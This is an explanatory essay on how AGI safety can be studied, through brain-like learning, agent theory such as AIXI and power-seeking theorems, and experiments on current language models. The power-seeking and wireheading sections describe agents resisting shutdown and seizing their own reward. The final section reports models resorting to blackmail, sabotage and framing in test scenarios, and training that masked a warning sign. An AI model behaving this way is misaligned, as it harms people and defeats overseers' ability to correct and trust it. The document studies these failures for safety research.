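# Studying the human brain as a guide to artificial general intelligence, compared with general theory and the study of today's AI systems

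## Three ways to study AGI before it exists

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a computer system that can reason and carry out tasks across the range that people can. It would learn an unfamiliar job, make a plan, notice that the plan had failed and try something else. Many researchers want to know how such a system would behave, and above all whether it would be safe, before anyone turns one on. They have no AGI to examine and no blueprint for one, so they have to reason from a general theory of agents, today's AI systems or the human brain.

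Some people think AGI already exists. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said in March 2026 that it had "already been achieved" (Fortune, 2026), and Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* agrees that it has arrived. Whether they are right depends largely on the definition. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) requires an AI to match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores the AI from 0 to 100% on the kinds of test that psychologists give people, where 100% means AGI. This is narrower than the definition above, because it measures thinking skills and leaves out acting on one's own. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of rival definitions, objects that the Hendrycks definition leaves open whether answering prompts well is enough.

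Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AGI safety researcher, judges whether a system is AGI by what it can accomplish on its own. His example, in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026), is writing a business plan, founding the company and building it up over some years to a billion dollars of annual revenue, all without human intervention. In January 2026 he judged that AI systems fell "wildly, comically short" of that. They have improved a good deal since, but no model released in 2026 has been around long enough to finish a job that takes years. Byrnes declines to say exactly where AGI begins, and he doesn't need to, because he wants to know what a system well past that point would be like.

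### The 2020 list

In April 2020, Byrnes began an essay, *Inner alignment in the brain*, by describing three ways to study AGI. The theory route is to think in general terms about intelligence and agency. Byrnes linked this to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, and to Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist known for a mathematical account of an ideal agent. The current-systems route is to study the AI systems of the time, as OpenAI, DeepMind and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, were doing. The brain route is to start with the human brain, the only known general intelligence, and use it to work out how people might build an AGI, what it might look like, and how they might use and control it safely.

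Byrnes named no institution for the brain route, which seemed to him "almost completely neglected", with plenty of easy results still to be had. This was an impression, not a count of researchers, and he gave it while explaining his own choice of work. His labels were also loose, since CHAI has produced a fair amount of mathematical theory. But the division has held up well as a way to sort arguments about AGI by what their authors were studying.

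In a footnote to the essay, Byrnes said he had learned a lot from other writers on the same forum who were already thinking hard about the brain. As he read them, they mostly wanted to understand the brain in order to find out what people value, and so what an AGI ought to do. He wanted to treat the brain as a model of a possible AGI algorithm and ask whether anyone could use such an algorithm safely. The two projects can draw on the same facts about neurons and still be of little use to each other. With a machine that fetches coffee, for example, someone studying human values might ask whether a person who orders a fourth cup would, on reflection, want it. Someone studying the brain as a design asks how a brain learns to fetch coffee, and what goals a machine that learned the same way would end up with. "Brain route" here always means the study of the brain as a design.

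### Guessing at aircraft in 1870

Reasoning about AGI today is a little like guessing in 1870 what aircraft would look like. Someone trying it then could have used some mechanics, inspected balloons and watched birds, which correspond roughly to general theory, the study of today's AI systems and the study of the human brain. Each would have taught them something true. Birds, unlike balloons, showed that something heavier than air can fly. But the aeroplane of 1903 had an engine and wings that did not flap, so a careful student of birds would have been badly wrong about part of its design.

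The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* draws a different lesson from the same history. It argues that the brain's complexity is almost no evidence that powerful AI will be hard to build, because evolution produces intricate things even where a simple design would work nearly as well. This helps the case for the brain route by suggesting that engineers could get by without most of the brain's detail. But if simple designs will do, the first one built may not draw on the brain at all. Byrnes gives a reason to expect otherwise, which is that some tasks have more or less one best method. Several people independently invented the fast Fourier transform, the standard quick way to split a signal into its frequencies, and he would expect aliens to use some version of it. The brain's way of figuring things out may be another such method. He doesn't call this a strong argument,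 and it isn't one, but the possibility is enough to justify some preparation.

The aircraft comparison also helps to separate two lists that people easily run together. One is the list of things to study: theory, current systems, the brain. The other is a list of machines that somebody might eventually build:

- a brain-like AGI, which is intelligent for the same algorithmic reasons as people are;
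- an AGI that descends from today's leading systems;
- something else, for instance the product of a vast computer simulation of evolution.

The ways of studying AGI do not match one-to-one with the kinds of AGI that might be built. A theorem about all agents that plan ahead would apply to any of these machines that met its assumptions. A machine-learning engineer who had never studied neuroscience could find the brain's methods by trial and error and so build a brain-like AGI, which is why Byrnes writes of "reverse-engineering (or reinventing)" them. And a neuroscientist could spend a career on the brain route, but if the first AGI turned out to be an enlarged chatbot, much of that work would not apply to it.

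Researchers can study brain-like AGI without recommending it, and Byrnes treats it as a scenario to prepare for. Even people who build AI disagree about how likely that scenario is. Fortune (2026) reported that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, said in January 2026 that "We're never going to get to human-level intelligence by training LLMs", the language models behind today's chatbots. His new company is pursuing systems that learn about the physical world from video. In his 2026 revision, Byrnes expects superintelligent brain-like AGI in 5 to 25 years, but adds that it might take more or less time.

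### A robot that fetches coffee

Defining "brain-like" precisely requires a few terms from machine learning, which a wheeled robot that fetches coffee from an office kitchen can illustrate. Its makers write a *learning algorithm*, a rule by which the system changes with experience, rather than programming the route. The robot's internal numbers are set at random, so at first it drives into desks. After thousands of attempts, the learning algorithm has adjusted the numbers so that the robot can get to the kitchen and back. The system with those numbers in place is the *trained model*. The learning algorithm may fill a few pages of code that its makers understand line by line. The trained model holds everything the robot has learned about doors, cups and people, in perhaps millions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand and that are hard to interpret. When Byrnes says that engineers might copy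 the brain's methods, he means something like the learning algorithm.

This robot learns by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and receives scores. Kevin Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length survey, gives the standard definitions. The *reward function* R(s, a) is the score for taking action a in state s: say 1 for handing over a full cup and 0 for everything else. The *policy* is the robot's rule for choosing an action in each state. The *value function* V(s) is the total reward the robot can expect from state s onwards if it keeps to its policy:

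V(s) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In one of Murphy's examples, γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it is 15 steps ahead and 0.84 if it is 17 steps ahead. When a robot is in the corridor with a full cup, the reward function returns 0 at every step until it reaches the desk, but the value function rises as the robot gets closer.

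The robot has to learn these values, and it can do so by checking each guess against the next one:

V(s) ← V(s) + η × (r + γV(s′) − V(s))

where s′ is the state the robot reaches next and η is a small number that sets the speed of learning. Suppose the robot rates the corridor at 0.50 and moves to the kitchen door, which it rates at 0.80, without any reward on the way. The part in brackets comes to 0.99 × 0.80 − 0.50, or 0.292. With η at 0.1, the corridor's rating goes up to about 0.53. Good news thus travels backwards, over many trips, from the delivered cup to the earliest moves that led to it. The method goes by the name of temporal-difference learning.

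*Actor-critic* reinforcement learning trains a policy, the actor, alongside a value function, the critic. If a robot delivers a cup after forty movements, the reward alone does not show which of them helped. The critic's ratings give a clue. If a left turn took the robot from a spot rated 0.50 to one rated 0.80, the turn probably helped, and the algorithm makes it more likely in future. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), a survey of learning methods for controlling machines, reports that this combination is usually more stable and efficient than adjusting the policy alone.

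A robot can do all of this using only habits and ratings, without a model of the office, but Murphy warns that such methods may need a great many interactions with the world before they find a good policy. *Model-based* reinforcement learning adds a learned model of the world, which predicts the state and reward that will follow each action. ("Model" has a narrower meaning here than in "trained model", which covers everything the system has learned.) If someone locks the kitchen door, a robot without a world model keeps pushing at it until it unlearns the habit through repeated failure, while a robot with one can work out, without moving, that it could go round by the meeting room.

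### What "brain-like" covers

Byrnes places brain-like AGI in this last family. He writes in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) that some algorithmic tricks in the human brain let people invent science from scratch and carry out big projects, and that a brain-like AGI would do the same kinds of things using the same tricks. He classes it as a "yet-to-be-invented" form of actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning. No existing program is an example, and the brain's version may differ from the textbook version in ways that matter. In terms of safety, he thinks brain-like AGI has more in common with MuZero, a DeepMind program that mastered Go and chess by learning a model of the game and planning with it, than with any chatbot.

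Brain-like AGI, as Byrnes uses the term, needs only the brain's learning algorithm and would start out ignorant. Whole brain emulation, in which engineers scan one person's brain and simulate it in detail, would instead copy a trained model, including its memories. Brain-like AGI also doesn't require artificial neurons that send brief electrical spikes, as some experimental chips do, because the brain's algorithm could run on ordinary chips. A machine with spiking neurons could also run a quite different algorithm.

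A brain-like machine need not have human motives, because the learning algorithm and the reward function are separate parts. Assuming that it must is the misreading with the most serious consequences. An algorithm that learns to serve coffee when a robot is rewarded for serving it will learn to spill coffee if the robot is rewarded for spills instead. In people, on Byrnes's account, the rewards come from innate circuits that make pain bad and food good when one is hungry. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes this as a "steering subsystem" beside a "learning subsystem". The source code of a brain-like AGI would have a "reward function slot", and its programmers could put whatever they liked in it.

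A *large language model* (LLM), the type of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, gets its abilities another way. Its makers first train it to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of human writing, and then adjust it, partly by reinforcement learning. An LLM asked how to fetch coffee gives sensible directions mainly because people write sensible directions, whereas the robot heads for the kitchen because doing so led to reward. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes attributes 99% of an LLM's competence to imitation, and illustrates this with a hard mathematical proof. An untrained network might produce the proof with a probability of 1 in 10⁵⁰, a network trained only on prediction 0.1% of the time, and the finished model, after reinforcement learning, 30% of the time. On those figures, prediction training accounts for 47 of the roughly 49.5 factors of ten by which the probability improves,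 which is nearer 95% than 99%. But Byrnes says he made the numbers up, and he allows that the balance could shift as companies do more reinforcement learning. How much LLMs rely on imitation is therefore a matter of degree, but a brain-like AGI, as he defines it, would involve no imitation of this kind.

*Alignment* is the problem of getting an AI to do what people want it to do. The podcast notes for Brain Inspired's *BI 151 Steve Byrnes* (2022) treat it as one part of AGI safety, the broader problem of preventing AGI from doing something bad. Alignment can fail in two ways in a system that learns from rewards. The coffee robot's makers may reward the wrong thing. If any full cup earns a point, the robot can take one from a colleague's desk. This mismatch between what people want and what the reward function scores is a failure of outer alignment. Alternatively, the reward function may be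 correct, but the robot may learn to pursue something that only coincided with reward during training, such as being in the kitchen. This is a failure of inner alignment, the term in the title of Byrnes's 2020 essay.

People are an example of the inner problem. Someone who wants to get out of debt has a goal that no innate circuit contains. A lifetime of rewards shaped that goal but did not determine it. In the discussion below his essay, Byrnes asked whether a designer could make a cortex-like learner settle reliably on goals chosen in advance. He wrote that he did not know, and that humans and animals did not seem to him strong evidence either way.

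## Starting from a general theory of agency

Researchers who start from theory look for results that hold for any capable agent, whatever its design, and that they could establish before anyone builds an AGI. The laws of thermodynamics are similar in that they cap the efficiency of every heat engine, regardless of its fuel. Theorists of agency have nothing as broad, but they have a complete definition of one ideal agent and several theorems that hold under narrower conditions.

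### AIXI

The ideal agent is Marcus Hutter's AIXI. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, built it from two older theories: decision theory, which tells an agent how to act when it knows the odds, and Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, which tells it how to predict when it doesn't. The agent acts in cycles. In cycle k it takes an action aₖ, and the environment returns an observation oₖ and a reward rₖ. This goes on until a final cycle m. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the whole agent in one line:

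aₖ = arg max_{aₖ} Σ_{oₖrₖ} … max_{aₘ} Σ_{oₘrₘ} (rₖ + … + rₘ) Σ_{q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ} 2^(−ℓ(q))

The equation is easiest to read from the right. Each q is a program that represents one way the world might be, taking the agent's actions as input and outputting observations and rewards. U is a universal computer that runs these programs, and ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits. A program counts only if it reproduces everything the agent has seen so far. Its weight is 2^(−ℓ(q)), which halves with each extra bit, so simple worlds start out more probable than complicated ones. The sum rₖ + … + rₘ is the reward still to come. The other sums average over the observations and rewards the agent might receive, and each max picks the best action given what the agent will have seen by then. The "arg max" at the front returns the first action of the best plan.

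Suppose the coffee robot runs on AIXI, faces two coffee machines, and gets a reward of 1 per cup. Two programs fit its experience so far. In program A, which is 3 bits long, the left machine gives one cup per press and the right machine is broken. In program B, which is 5 bits long, the left machine gives one cup and the right machine gives four. (Real programs would be far longer.) The weights are 1/8 and 1/32, so A has 80% of the total and B has 20%.

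With one press remaining, the left machine is worth 1 cup and the right is worth 0.2 × 4, or 0.8, so the robot presses left. With two presses remaining, pressing left twice yields 2 cups. If the robot presses right first, it learns which program is true. Under A it gets nothing and then presses left for 1 cup, and under B it gets 4 cups from each press. The average is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 8, or 2.4 cups, so the robot presses right first. The formula has no added term for curiosity, but the robot still explores when there is enough time left to use what it learns.

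*From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes how AIXI also serves as a yardstick for intelligence. Shane Legg and Hutter defined an agent's intelligence as its expected total reward across all computable environments, with simpler ones weighted more heavily, and by that definition no agent can score higher than AIXI. But the weights depend on which universal computer one starts with, and a bad choice can make the agent perform very badly. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) discusses a "dogmatic prior", which makes the agent believe that it will lose all future reward if it departs from a fixed way of behaving. Adding a 2-bit program C to the example shows the effect. In C, the left machine works as before, but one press on the right machine ends all reward forever. C gets 8/13 of the total weight, so the robot now presses left however many presses remain, and never finds out whether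 C is true.

Nobody can run AIXI because the last sum covers every program that fits the history, and no procedure can determine in general which programs will produce their next output and which will loop forever. A computer could produce better and better estimates of the right action, but there would be no way to know when they had settled. Simplified versions do run, and Hutter reports that one learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being told the rules.

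### An agent inside its world

AIXI is also defined as separate from the world it acts on. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to someone playing a video game, who sees a screen and presses buttons but does not think the game is simulating them. Every program on AIXI's list is computable, but AIXI is not, so no world on the list contains AIXI. A robot built this way could learn that spilt coffee ruins carpets, but it could not represent the fact that coffee spilt on its own processor would change how it makes decisions.

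A real AGI would be a physical object, smaller than its surroundings and made of the same stuff. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) ask what a theory of such an agent would need and find four gaps in existing theory.

One problem is in decision theory. AIXI picks the action with the best result, which assumes that each action has a definite result to look up. But an agent that is part of the world can reason about its own behaviour, which makes it unclear what "if I did something else" means. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent can take a $5 or a $10 note and acts on whatever it can prove about itself. If it found a proof of the sentence "if I take the 5 I get $5, and if I take the 10 I get $0", it would take the 5. The first half would then be true, and the second half would count as true in logic because the agent never took the 10. So a proof of the sentence would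 make the sentence true. By Löb's theorem, in mathematical logic, a system that can prove this about a sentence can also prove the sentence itself. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

The next gap is in world-models. An agent cannot hold a full model of a world that includes itself, so the truth is never among its hypotheses. Many guarantees about learning assume that the truth is among them. Otherwise, the agent's beliefs can swing back and forth forever, and its estimates of hidden causes can be badly wrong. The agent will also miss some consequences of its beliefs, but ordinary probability theory assumes that it sees them all.

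Demski and Garrabrant call the third gap robust delegation. An agent that improves itself, or builds a smarter successor, needs a way to ensure that the successor keeps its goals. People building an AGI likewise need to ensure that it pursues their goals. If they give it a measurable proxy for what they want, the proxy tends to stop tracking what they want when the AGI optimises hard for it. For example, a basketball coach who picks players by height alone can miss shorter players who are more skilled.

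The fourth is subsystem alignment, a general form of the inner alignment problem. A search through a large enough space of possible programs may find one that pursues its own goals.

The theory has progressed since AIXI. Researchers at MIRI built a version that can include agents like itself among its hypotheses. It relies on an imaginary device called a reflective oracle, which answers at random wherever a definite answer would cause a paradox. This version still needs unlimited computing power. Wyeth and Hutter examined the most obvious repair, in which AIXI predicts its own actions by the same method as everything else. They proved that on some sequences of actions, this agent fails to learn even a world that repeats each action back to it. However, they let an adversary choose the actions, and they do not know whether the agent would ever choose such a sequence itself.

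### Why many goals favour staying switched on

A robot that fetches coffee and a robot that waters plants both need battery power, and both fail if somebody switches them off before they finish. This pattern is called *instrumental convergence*. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's standard statement of it, some intermediate aims help with a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized part of this idea in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, and a small case shows how their argument works.

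Suppose a robot is at a fork. The left branch leads to a switch that turns it off permanently. The right branch leads to a corridor with three rooms, and the robot can stay in any of them forever. If its only goal is to maximize its average reward over an endless future, the rewards it collects on the way don't matter, and its best policy is to end up in whichever of the four final states has the highest reward. Any four different reward values can be assigned to these states in 24 ways. The "off" state gets the highest value in 6 of them and one of the rooms gets it in the other 18, so avoiding the switch is optimal for three quarters of these reward functions. With 99 rooms, the share would be 99%.

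Turner and colleagues prove the general case by pairing. For any reward function that favours the left branch, swap the rewards of the "off" state and one of the rooms, and the result favours the right. They also define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over reward functions of (V*(s) − R(s))

V*(s) is the value of state s to an agent that acts optimally from there, and the factor in front converts a total into an amount per step. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, the "off" state has a power of 1/2 and the corridor has 3/4.

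The result holds only if the agent behaves optimally in a finite world that it can observe completely, and if the options on one side of a choice include a copy of the options on the other. For the result about shutdown, the agent must also care about the long run, because an agent that wants only the next moment's reward has no general reason to avoid being switched off. Turner and colleagues proved that most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown in such worlds, but they only conjectured that agents would tend to gather resources at other agents' expense. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) cites later extensions to some agents that fall short of optimal and to agents that learn their own goals. Gaining power isn't always the best choice, though. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), includes a small world in which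 the step towards more power is best for only a third of random reward functions.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) doubts that any of this shows AI to be an existential threat. He separates three claims: that power would help with many goals, that agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

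This is a fair objection to Bostrom's wording, which moves from "useful" to "likely to be pursued" in one sentence. It is a weaker objection to the theorem, where a reward function covers everything the agent cares about, including its scruples. The reward functions counted include that of a robot that would rather be switched off than hurt someone. The theorem does not establish how likely training is to produce a reward function of that kind. Turner and colleagues count every rearrangement equally, and they acknowledge that designers are trying to choose a good one. Thorstad accepts that training may give an AI somewhat wrong goals without anyone noticing, but argues that nobody has yet given good reason to expect goals wrong enough for a catastrophe. He reports that when he asked the chatbot GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave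 sensible moral reasons. That is some evidence that it understands the question, but a chat is a poor guide to what a system will do when it has a goal and the means to act on it.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) proves that no notion of power that counts as a convergent goal can rank all of an agent's options, so in many situations the idea that agents seek power can't be used to predict what they will do. It argues that the idea is more predictive when an agent has a chance of absolute or nearly absolute power.

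### Seizing the reward

AIXI maximises a reward signal, and a capable enough agent might find it easiest to do so by taking control of the signal. This is usually called *wireheading*. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau studied it by giving agents modelled on AIXI a "delusion box", a device between the world and the agent's senses. The agent can program the box to change what it observes, including the reward. A coffee robot could program the box so that its sensors always show that it has delivered a full cup.

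Ring and Orseau argue that a reward-seeking agent will use the box. Let P be the probability the agent assigns to the box existing, and let r̄ be the average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, that it expects from honest work. Using the box is worth at least P, since the agent gets the maximum reward of 1 if the box is real. Honest work is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P). The agent will therefore choose the box once P is greater than 1/(2 − r̄). This threshold is about 67% for an agent that expects 0.5 from honest work and about 91% for one that expects 0.9.

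Ring and Orseau compared this reward-seeking agent with three others. An agent that seeks a goal defined by its observations also uses the box, and so does one rewarded for correct predictions, because the box can give it observations that are easy to predict. An agent that seeks knowledge doesn't use the box consistently, since it learns nothing from observations it has fabricated. Ring and Orseau then let the world alter the agent's code. In a simplified case, the best policy for the reward-seeker became the same as for an agent whose only goal is to survive, because once its reward is at the maximum, the only remaining threat is that someone will change or delete it. Hutter had guessed that AIXI would probably not hack its own rewards, because doing so would lead to its death and so to little reward in the long run. But that would only deter an agent that could not protect itself while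 it used the box.

These arguments use mathematical notation, but they are not complete proofs, as *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) points out. They also depend on what the agent maximises. Demski and Garrabrant describe an alternative from Daniel Dewey, in which the agent uses its current utility function to evaluate each plan's expected outcome. A plan to tamper with the reward then scores badly, because it leaves the robot with a false reading and no coffee. This removes the agent's incentive to fool itself, but somebody still has to write the utility function or find a safe way for the agent to learn it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a related danger in the learning case, called *feedback tampering*, in which the agent influences the information that is supposed to correct its reward function.

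### A theorem about world models

Some results from this approach make no assumption about rewards. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in a broad class of simple worlds, an agent cannot become general through habits alone but must learn how its world works.

The world in their theorem has a finite number of states, the agent can observe all of it, its rules never change, and every state is reachable from every other. The agent receives a goal and picks actions. A goal can be a sequence of up to n steps, such as "go to the kitchen, then press the button, then return", or a choice between such sequences. On every goal of this kind, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Under these assumptions, anyone who can see how the agent responds to different goals can work out the probability P that a given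 action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most:

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If an action works half the time, δ is 0.1, and the agent can handle goals of 101 steps, the error is at most 0.075. For goals of 10,001 steps, it is at most 0.0075. So an agent that can carry out long plans must hold accurate information about its world, even if it fails fairly often.

The proof offers the agent either-or goals. For example, a robot might have to choose whether it succeeds if a coffee machine works at most 70 times in 100 presses or if it works more often than that. A competent robot picks the likelier option. An observer can vary the number to find where the robot switches, which reveals how reliable the machine is. The method does not work on an agent whose goals concern only the immediate result of its next action, and Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent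 need not have a world model.

They also tested a version of the method on agents in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the recovered model was still accurate on average and improved as the agents mastered longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to worlds the agent can only partly see. Both versions show that the agent's behaviour contains information about its world, but not that the agent uses this information to plan.

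### Two current programmes

Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda is an attempt to build a mathematical theory of agents that covers both people and AIs and defines what it means for one to be aligned with the other. It starts from the problem that an agent's hypotheses never include the true world. In Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions, and the agent chooses the policy with the best worst case across the set. A robot could then believe that the coffee machine works at least 70% of the time and hold no view about the rest of the building. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), Alexander Appel and Kosoy proved limits on how much such a learner loses compared with one that knew the right hypothesis from the start. Kosoy's *Ambiguous Online Learning* (2025) deals with learners that may give several answers at once. It shows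 that, apart from logarithmic factors, the number of mistakes they make over N rounds either stays constant or grows like √N or N, depending on their starting hypotheses. Both results are about learning, and the definition of alignment would have to build on them.

John Wentworth studies natural abstractions, which are concepts that very different minds would all arrive at because the world makes them useful. If "cup" and "tree" are such concepts, people might be able to find them inside an AI and refer to them when they give it goals. Wentworth's main tool is the *natural latent*, a summary of a system that you can still work out when any one part is missing. Once you know the summary, learning about one part doesn't help you predict the others. The temperature of a gas is roughly like this. In *Natural Latents* (2025), Wentworth and David Lorell considered two agents that make the same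 predictions but explain them with different hidden variables. They showed that the natural-latent conditions guarantee that one agent's variables can be translated into the other's. Agents that only predict about equally well don't meet the exact version of the same-predictions assumption. Two agents can also share the concept of a cup but differ in whether they want cups.

### The goals that theory leaves open

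Most of this mathematics would apply to a brain-like AGI, to the extent that the machine met its conditions. But it does not determine which goals the machine would have. AIXI's reward comes from outside the formula, Turner and colleagues count across all reward functions, and Richens and colleagues give the agent its goal at the start. If the robot rewarded for serving coffee and the one rewarded for spilling it become capable enough, both will contain a model of the office, and both may have a reason to avoid the off switch. To predict which one will serve the coffee, we need to look at their reward functions.

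Even that may not be enough, because inner alignment can fail. Predicting whether it will requires studying the particular learning algorithm and the experience it learned from. The wireheading argument has the same limit, because it applies to agents that pursue the reward signal itself, and whether a cortex-like learner would do so depends on how it learns.

Demski and Garrabrant answer the complaint that theorists' models are unrealistic by imagining a programmer who objects that nobody could ever run some abstract model. The theorist replies that the model is meant to help people understand something that will also matter in programs they do run. This is a good answer to objections about computing power. On goals, the theorists' best reply is that nobody can yet say precisely what it means to point a physical system at something people value, so designers who study one particular learner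 may still be unable to state what they are trying to achieve. Demski and Garrabrant also accept that an idealisation can leave out what one wanted to study, which is their main complaint about AIXI. Designers can therefore use theory to learn what to watch for, such as a reason for the system to resist shutdown, but they have to study the learner itself to find out whether the problem will arise.

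MIRI, where Demski and Garrabrant wrote *Embedded Agency*, has moved away from this work. In 2020 it reported limited progress on a separate, mostly unpublished set of research directions begun in 2017. In January 2024 it announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research, because it thought alignment research extremely unlikely to succeed in time to prevent a catastrophe. Its agent-foundations researchers left later that year. MIRI gave a shortage of time as the reason and did not claim that the theory was a dead end.

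## Starting from today's AI systems

MIRI's researchers thought they were running out of time, and anyone else who expects AGI soon has the same reason to put general theory aside and work on existing AI systems. Paul Christiano, who later led alignment research at OpenAI, made the case for this in 2016. He asked what would happen if engineers built AGI with methods they already had, such as neural networks and reinforcement learning, and a lot of computing power, without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence. He called such a system *prosaic AGI*, and people now call the work of making it safe *prosaic alignment*.

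### Christiano's argument

Christiano put the chance of prosaic AGI, meaning AGI built with known methods, above 10%, and thought this was enough to make it the main focus of alignment research. If known methods are sufficient, AGI could come early, when few people have worked on safety and each hour of work counts for more. He guessed that an hour was worth perhaps ten times as much if AGI arrived within 15 years as if it came later. Even if AGI needed new ideas, it would probably still use many of the old techniques, so some of the safety work would carry over.

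But nobody in 2016 knew the details of the system they were trying to make safe. Christiano responded by putting a bound on how much this could matter. In the worst case, a safety method works for only one design of AGI. A researcher who works on the most likely design, which has probability p, will then have done useful work with probability p, so knowing the design in advance would make them at most 1/p times as effective. If the most likely design has a 40% chance, that factor is 2.5, which is hardly a reason to wait. The bound is less reassuring if there are so many possible designs that even the most likely has only a 5% chance, because the factor is then 20.

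Some researchers at MIRI thought that nobody could align a prosaic AGI without a much deeper understanding of intelligence. Christiano replied that it is very hard to show that a problem has no solution, because that means ruling out every possible approach. He added that if these researchers were right, people needed strong evidence of it soon, because developers would then have to avert a catastrophe by agreeing not to build such systems.

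He pictured prosaic AGI as a system trained by reinforcement learning, and imagined one running a company for profit. It might make cheaper goods, but it might also manipulate governments and extort its rivals, and its shareholders would have no ready way to make it serve their interests rather than maximise a number. Developers instead built LLMs, which learn mostly by imitation. So even someone who correctly guesses that known methods will go a long way can be wrong about which will matter most.

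The main advantage of working on current systems is that researchers can test their claims. Turner and colleagues proved that many goals give an agent a reason to avoid being switched off. A researcher with access to a current model can tell it that an engineer is about to switch it off, count how often it resists, then change its training and count again. It is hard to know how far the result extends, because the model is not an AGI and no test covers everything it might do.

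### From one test to other situations

In 2025, Anthropic reported that AI models from several companies, including its own Claude 4 models, sometimes resorted to blackmail when an engineer in a fictional scenario was about to shut them down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues looked for the cause and compared several remedies in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). They used three *honeypots*, invented situations that give a model a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. The model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the unethical option 22% of the time on average.

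Training the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which an AI declines the unethical option brought the rate down only to 15%. The researchers then gave extra instructions to the model that wrote the examples, such as to be open about its uncertainty and to leave final decisions to people. They removed these instructions before training, but the answers now contained more reasoning about why the unethical option was wrong. Training on these answers brought the rate down to about 3%, and a larger set of the same kind brought it to about 1%.

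Another set of examples produced the same improvement with 3 million tokens (short fragments of text), compared with about 85 million tokens of near-copies of the test. In these examples, the user rather than the AI faces an ethical dilemma, and the AI only gives advice. Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to fit its *constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without that rewriting, the rate was 19%.

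The near-copies were inefficient and, more seriously, they lowered the model's score on the honeypots without reducing its misbehaviour on a separate, broader audit. Anyone who looked only at the honeypots would have thought the problem was nearly solved, when the training had mostly removed the warning sign. The model trained on advice also did better on the audit, which is much stronger evidence that its behaviour had changed generally.

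Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, so in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what it had learned from human writing. They think it treated the honeypot as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as AIs in such stories tend to. As evidence, they found that the model misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. They then trained a model on documents about the constitution and on new stories about well-behaved AIs, and its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. In another experiment, the benefit of such documents lasted through reinforcement learning on tasks meant to make the model harmless.

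These advances have made LLMs behave better, and they came from experiments that no proof could have replaced. But the remedy works by changing what a model expects an AI character to do. A brain-like AGI that learned from reward, without first imitating human text, might have no such expectations. Even for LLMs, Kutasov and colleagues do not believe their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

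### Failures that a benchmark can measure

If experiments are the strength of this approach, AI systems can add to it by running experiments themselves. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave Claude Opus 4.8 this job. They chose ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and giving in to *jailbreaks* (tricks that get a model to help with something harmful). For each failure, they picked a small open model prone to it. Five copies of Claude then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each read earlier research, invented a training method, spent about half an hour training the small model on one processor, looked at the score and tried again.

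The score measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect one the new method had closed:

closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

If training raises a model's rate of honest answers from 40% to 70%, it has closed half the gap to 100%. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the overall score was their geometric mean, which drops sharply when a method does poorly on any one of them. A method that closed 50% of the gap on one benchmark and 2% on another would have an ordinary average of 26% but a geometric mean of 10%.

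For each of the ten failures, the best method also improved the model on another benchmark that the automated researchers never saw. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger, and nearly all of the gains also appeared in open-ended conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic reported that the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap for deception, while human researchers closed 20%.

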